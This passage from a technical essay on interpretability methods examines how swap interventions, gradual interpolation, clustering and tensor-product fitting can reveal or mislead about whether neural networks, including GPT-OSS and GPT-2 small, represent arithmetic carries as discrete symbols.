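A continuous quantity can also pass the swap tests if the researcher looks only at the answer. If a network finds carries by adding values, the last two digits in 342 + 215 give 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57, short of the 1 needed for a carry. Replacing this total with 0.87 would leave the hundreds digit at 5, as a swap within a class should. The scores could reveal the difference, because 0.87 is closer to the threshold and might make the network less certain.

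Moving between the two states in small steps gives more information. If *h*₀ is a state for "never carries" and *h*₁ is one for "always carries", the researcher inserts

*h*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *t* *h*₁

and raises *t* from 0 to 1. The scores should change in a step if the network uses a vocabulary, and steadily if the representation is continuous.

The most likely digit will jump in either case. Suppose the network's score, or logit, for 5 starts 10 points above its logit for 6 and falls steadily until it is 10 points below. The top answer switches suddenly at the halfway point. The probability of 6 also looks much like a step, rising from 5% to 95% between 35% and 65% of the way along. Only the logits show that the change was steady.

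Checking only whether the top answer changes can also hide a real effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model must choose between two names. One intervention cut the average gap between the names' logits by 46.7% but changed the model's prediction only 4.2% of the time. Three components with effects of that size could together change the answer reliably.

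Even a step in the logits could come from a later layer that applies a threshold to a continuous quantity, so the researcher should measure the layers between the altered state and the logits to find where the gradual change becomes a step. If the network uses angles, the researcher should move the state around the circle, because a straight line between opposite points passes through the centre, where the angle is undefined. Most intermediate states never occur in normal use, so the researcher should use gradual moves alongside swaps of real states.

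The table gives the typical predictions for each explanation. Here an artefact is a set of clusters that later layers do not use.

| Test | Vocabulary | Continuous representation | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap within a class | Scores barely change | Scores shift with the quantity, though the top digit may not | No effect related to the clusters |
| Swap between classes | The answer follows the carry rule, whichever sum supplied the state | The answer changes if the quantity crosses a threshold, and the scores depend on the source | No change that follows the carry rule |
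| Move gradually | Scores stay level, switch, then level off | Scores change steadily | No systematic change |
| Replace states with class codes | Right codes preserve the answers and wrong codes change them | A few codes cause errors, especially near thresholds | Right and wrong codes have the same effect |
| Try unfamiliar inputs | The same codes and rules work | The same formula may work, but the fitted codes may not | The clusters may no longer match the classes |

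### Unfamiliar inputs

Codes that reproduce a network's behaviour on familiar inputs can fail on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this mainly with nested brackets. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They then tested the networks on predicting closing brackets whose partners were at least 10 positions earlier. The networks were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

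An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with "key" vectors from the available positions. Friedman and colleagues clustered the second layer's queries and keys with k-means, using 1,000 training strings, then replaced each vector with its cluster's centre. With 16 clusters each for queries and keys, most clusters corresponded to particular depths, and queries usually matched keys of the same depth, which looks like a vocabulary of depths.

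The clustered network behaved much like the original on familiar patterns but matched it less closely on new patterns and deeper nesting. The researchers plotted this gap without stating its exact size. They found the same problem when they kept only the main directions in which the vectors varied. Four directions were enough to match nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns, but the match was considerably worse on new patterns, which the original still handled almost perfectly.

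The gap also appeared in four-layer transformers trained to complete Java code, where the researchers reduced the number of directions without clustering. When they simplified one attention head and tested words that had appeared earlier in the same function, the simplified model agreed with the original 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap. In another task, translating short instructions into commands, clustering produced a small but consistent gap on longer sequences and no clear gap on new combinations of words.

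A simplified network can also outperform the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position, accuracy on deeply nested brackets rose slightly. Someone studying only this version would overestimate how well the original generalizes.

A mismatch on new inputs does not prove that the network lacks codes. Clusters fitted to depths up to 10 have no code for a depth of 11, and the researchers suggest that including deeper examples might narrow the gap. Carries pose the same problem, because a sample of 1,000 random five-digit sums has only about a 4% chance of including even one of the longest cascades. A researcher could fit the codes on sums that include every carry class and some short cascades, then test them on longer cascades. If the network handles carries by combining a few codes, the fitted codes should still work.

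### Symbols without clusters

All these tests assume that the researcher has found the right parts to replace or swap. Clustering may miss those parts if one hidden state combines several symbols. McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to look for such combinations directly. It describes each hidden state with the filler-and-role equation, a sum of symbols bound to positions by tensor products. The researcher proposes the symbols and positions, and DISCOVER learns a vector for each.

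DISCOVER fits this equation to the network's hidden states without using the network's answers. It then replaces the real states with the equation's output and runs the rest of the network. The real states no longer affect the answer, so a correct answer shows that the equation captured what the later layers needed.

The small networks in these experiments copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters, and did no arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of each of four kinds of network, including two kinds of transformer, on each task. When the equation described each letter's position by counting from both ends of the list, the networks reproduced over 99% of test lists exactly in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other. An equation with no positions did poorly. So did most equations that described each letter's position by its neighbours,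 even though they had 729 possible positions instead of 21. Having more adjustable vectors therefore doesn't explain the success.

The researchers also edited individual symbols. A network trained to reverse lists normally turned WXC into CXW. When they subtracted the vector for "C in third place" and added the one for "D in third place", the network wrote DXW. Such edits almost always worked in the networks that had to store a whole list in one vector.

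GPT-OSS, the language model used for the arithmetic tests, kept nearly all its accuracy when values from the equation replaced its hidden states for the input. Editing a single number also worked almost every time. In −2 + 3 × −4, for example, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Swapping the positions of two numbers worked 97.8% of the time. Across all six tasks, which also included logic, code and grammar, the 31 kinds of edit had an average success rate of 90.3%.

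The next test withheld some pairings while fitting the equation. For example, the fitting data might include 3 in second or third place but never in first. If GPT-OSS uses the same symbol for 3 everywhere, the equation should still work when 3 comes first. In validation tests with two unfamiliar pairings, the equation succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time on the other tasks. On arithmetic it succeeded 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from a method that knew the right digits but had to guess where two of them belonged. The equation also worked well on new pairings in most of the small networks.

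This test matters because a good fit on familiar pairings is weak evidence of reusable symbols. McCoy and colleagues built a network that gave every pairing of letter and position its own unrelated random vector. DISCOVER reproduced the network well on familiar pairings but failed completely on new ones. The arithmetic results therefore support the claim that GPT-OSS's hidden states contain separate, editable parts, but they do not establish that the model uses the same symbol for 3 in every position.

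A symbolic code does not have to form clusters. In one of McCoy and colleagues' illustrations, A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and a two-letter list is a point in a plane, so CA is at (3, 1). The nine possible lists form an evenly spaced three-by-three grid. Each letter has its own code, but the grid has no natural groups. Grouping the points by their first letter, or by their second, gives three clusters with a total squared error of 6. K-means can reduce this to 4.5 by choosing a square of four points, a row of three and a pair. This division matches neither letter, so a researcher who relied on clusters would miss the symbolic structure.

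The method is less informative about whether the parts are discrete. It learns a separate vector for each digit, so it would fit equally well if those vectors lay around a circle. The edits also replaced digits only with other digits, not with points between them. The equation has no term for the product of two numbers, so it describes how GPT-OSS stores the problem more than how it calculates the answer.

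McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are only approximately symbolic. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's hidden state at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the real states of a middle layer and 96% from the versions produced by the equation, although it had trained only on real states. They interpret the real states as a noisy form of the structure the equation describes.

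### When any algorithm fits

The main objection to swap tests is about how researchers choose what to swap. Researchers commonly train a reversible map that gives the hidden state new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to a variable such as the carry. They then swap those coordinates between inputs and reverse the map. The map is usually linear, so each new coordinate corresponds to a direction in the original space.

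*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it if the map can be any reversible function. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden states. Because the states then still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect perform the algorithm itself and choose a state that produces the required output. A network that adds by some other method could then appear to use carry classes.

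This also happened in experiments, including with networks that could not do the task. One set of tests used Pythia language models and the same kind of two-name sentences that Makelov and colleagues used. The proposed algorithm recorded the order of the names, then used it to choose the answer. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect even when the models had random weights. In the largest model, which has 410 million parameters, it was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. With linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

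A linear map can mislead too, as Makelov and colleagues show with a network small enough to check by hand. The network turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always *x*, and it depends on the input only through the third value, because the second is always 0 and the output ignores the first.

Suppose the input is 3 and the researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 7. The hidden states are (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). Swapping the third value gives (3, 0, 7) and an output of 7. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two values, gives (5, 2, 3), and the output is also 7, from 2 × 2 + 3. This second swap works without changing the third value, which normally carries the information. It uses the difference between the inputs in the first value to change the second, which affects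 the output through a pathway the network never normally uses.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. The direction that cut the logit gap by 46.7% was in an MLP block that seemed to contribute little to the task. Swapping the block's entire activation slightly strengthened the right answer. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. Under a similar check, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the other name has the higher logit on average, as the researchers intended.

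Small arithmetic networks are susceptible to this illusion. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has 512 MLP units but a 128-dimensional residual stream, so at least 384 independent directions in the units' activations have no effect on the MLP block's output. A researcher who finds a "carry" direction in those activations should remove the part that has no effect on the output and repeat the swap. Swapping the block's whole output is another useful check.

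### Limiting the explanation

One reply to the flexible-map objection is to keep the map simple, for example by requiring it to be linear. A linear map can add two stored digits, but it can't apply the threshold that turns their sum into a carry, so it is less likely to perform a computation that the network itself doesn't. Requiring linearity still assumes something about how networks store information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that without this assumption there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, and that networks may well store some variables non-linearly.

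Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on other inputs. But the researchers measured the match for the random language models on held-out examples, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough. For carries, a researcher could learn the map from some digit pairs, test it on the rest, and then try longer carry cascades. A map that only looks up each pair would have no basis for classifying a new one. Repeating the procedure on an untrained network would show how much the map can do without anything the network learned.

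A third reply is to judge explanations by whether they lead to short proofs that a network performs well, as Gross and colleagues proposed in 2024. Checking every input is always a valid proof, but it can be very long. A good explanation should shorten the proof by showing which differences between inputs can be ignored.

A carry vocabulary could shorten such a proof from 10 billion checks, one for each ordered pair of five-digit numbers (counting those with leading zeros), to fewer than 2,000. A researcher would first check that each of the 100 digit pairs in each of the five columns produces the right codes, which takes 500 checks. Each of the last five digits of the answer then depends on the last digit of its column's sum and the carry classes to its right, and the leading digit depends on the five classes, which leaves at most 1,453 combinations to check. The researcher would also have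 to prove that all remaining variation in the hidden states was too small to change an answer. A flexible map fitted to a random network would not shorten the proof, because that network's answers are mostly wrong.

However, a short proof is not necessarily evidence of a discrete code. Yip and colleagues' bound on the error in modular addition also avoids checking every input, but it relies on a continuous formula. The bound was far above the actual error, so even a good explanation may lead to a loose guarantee.
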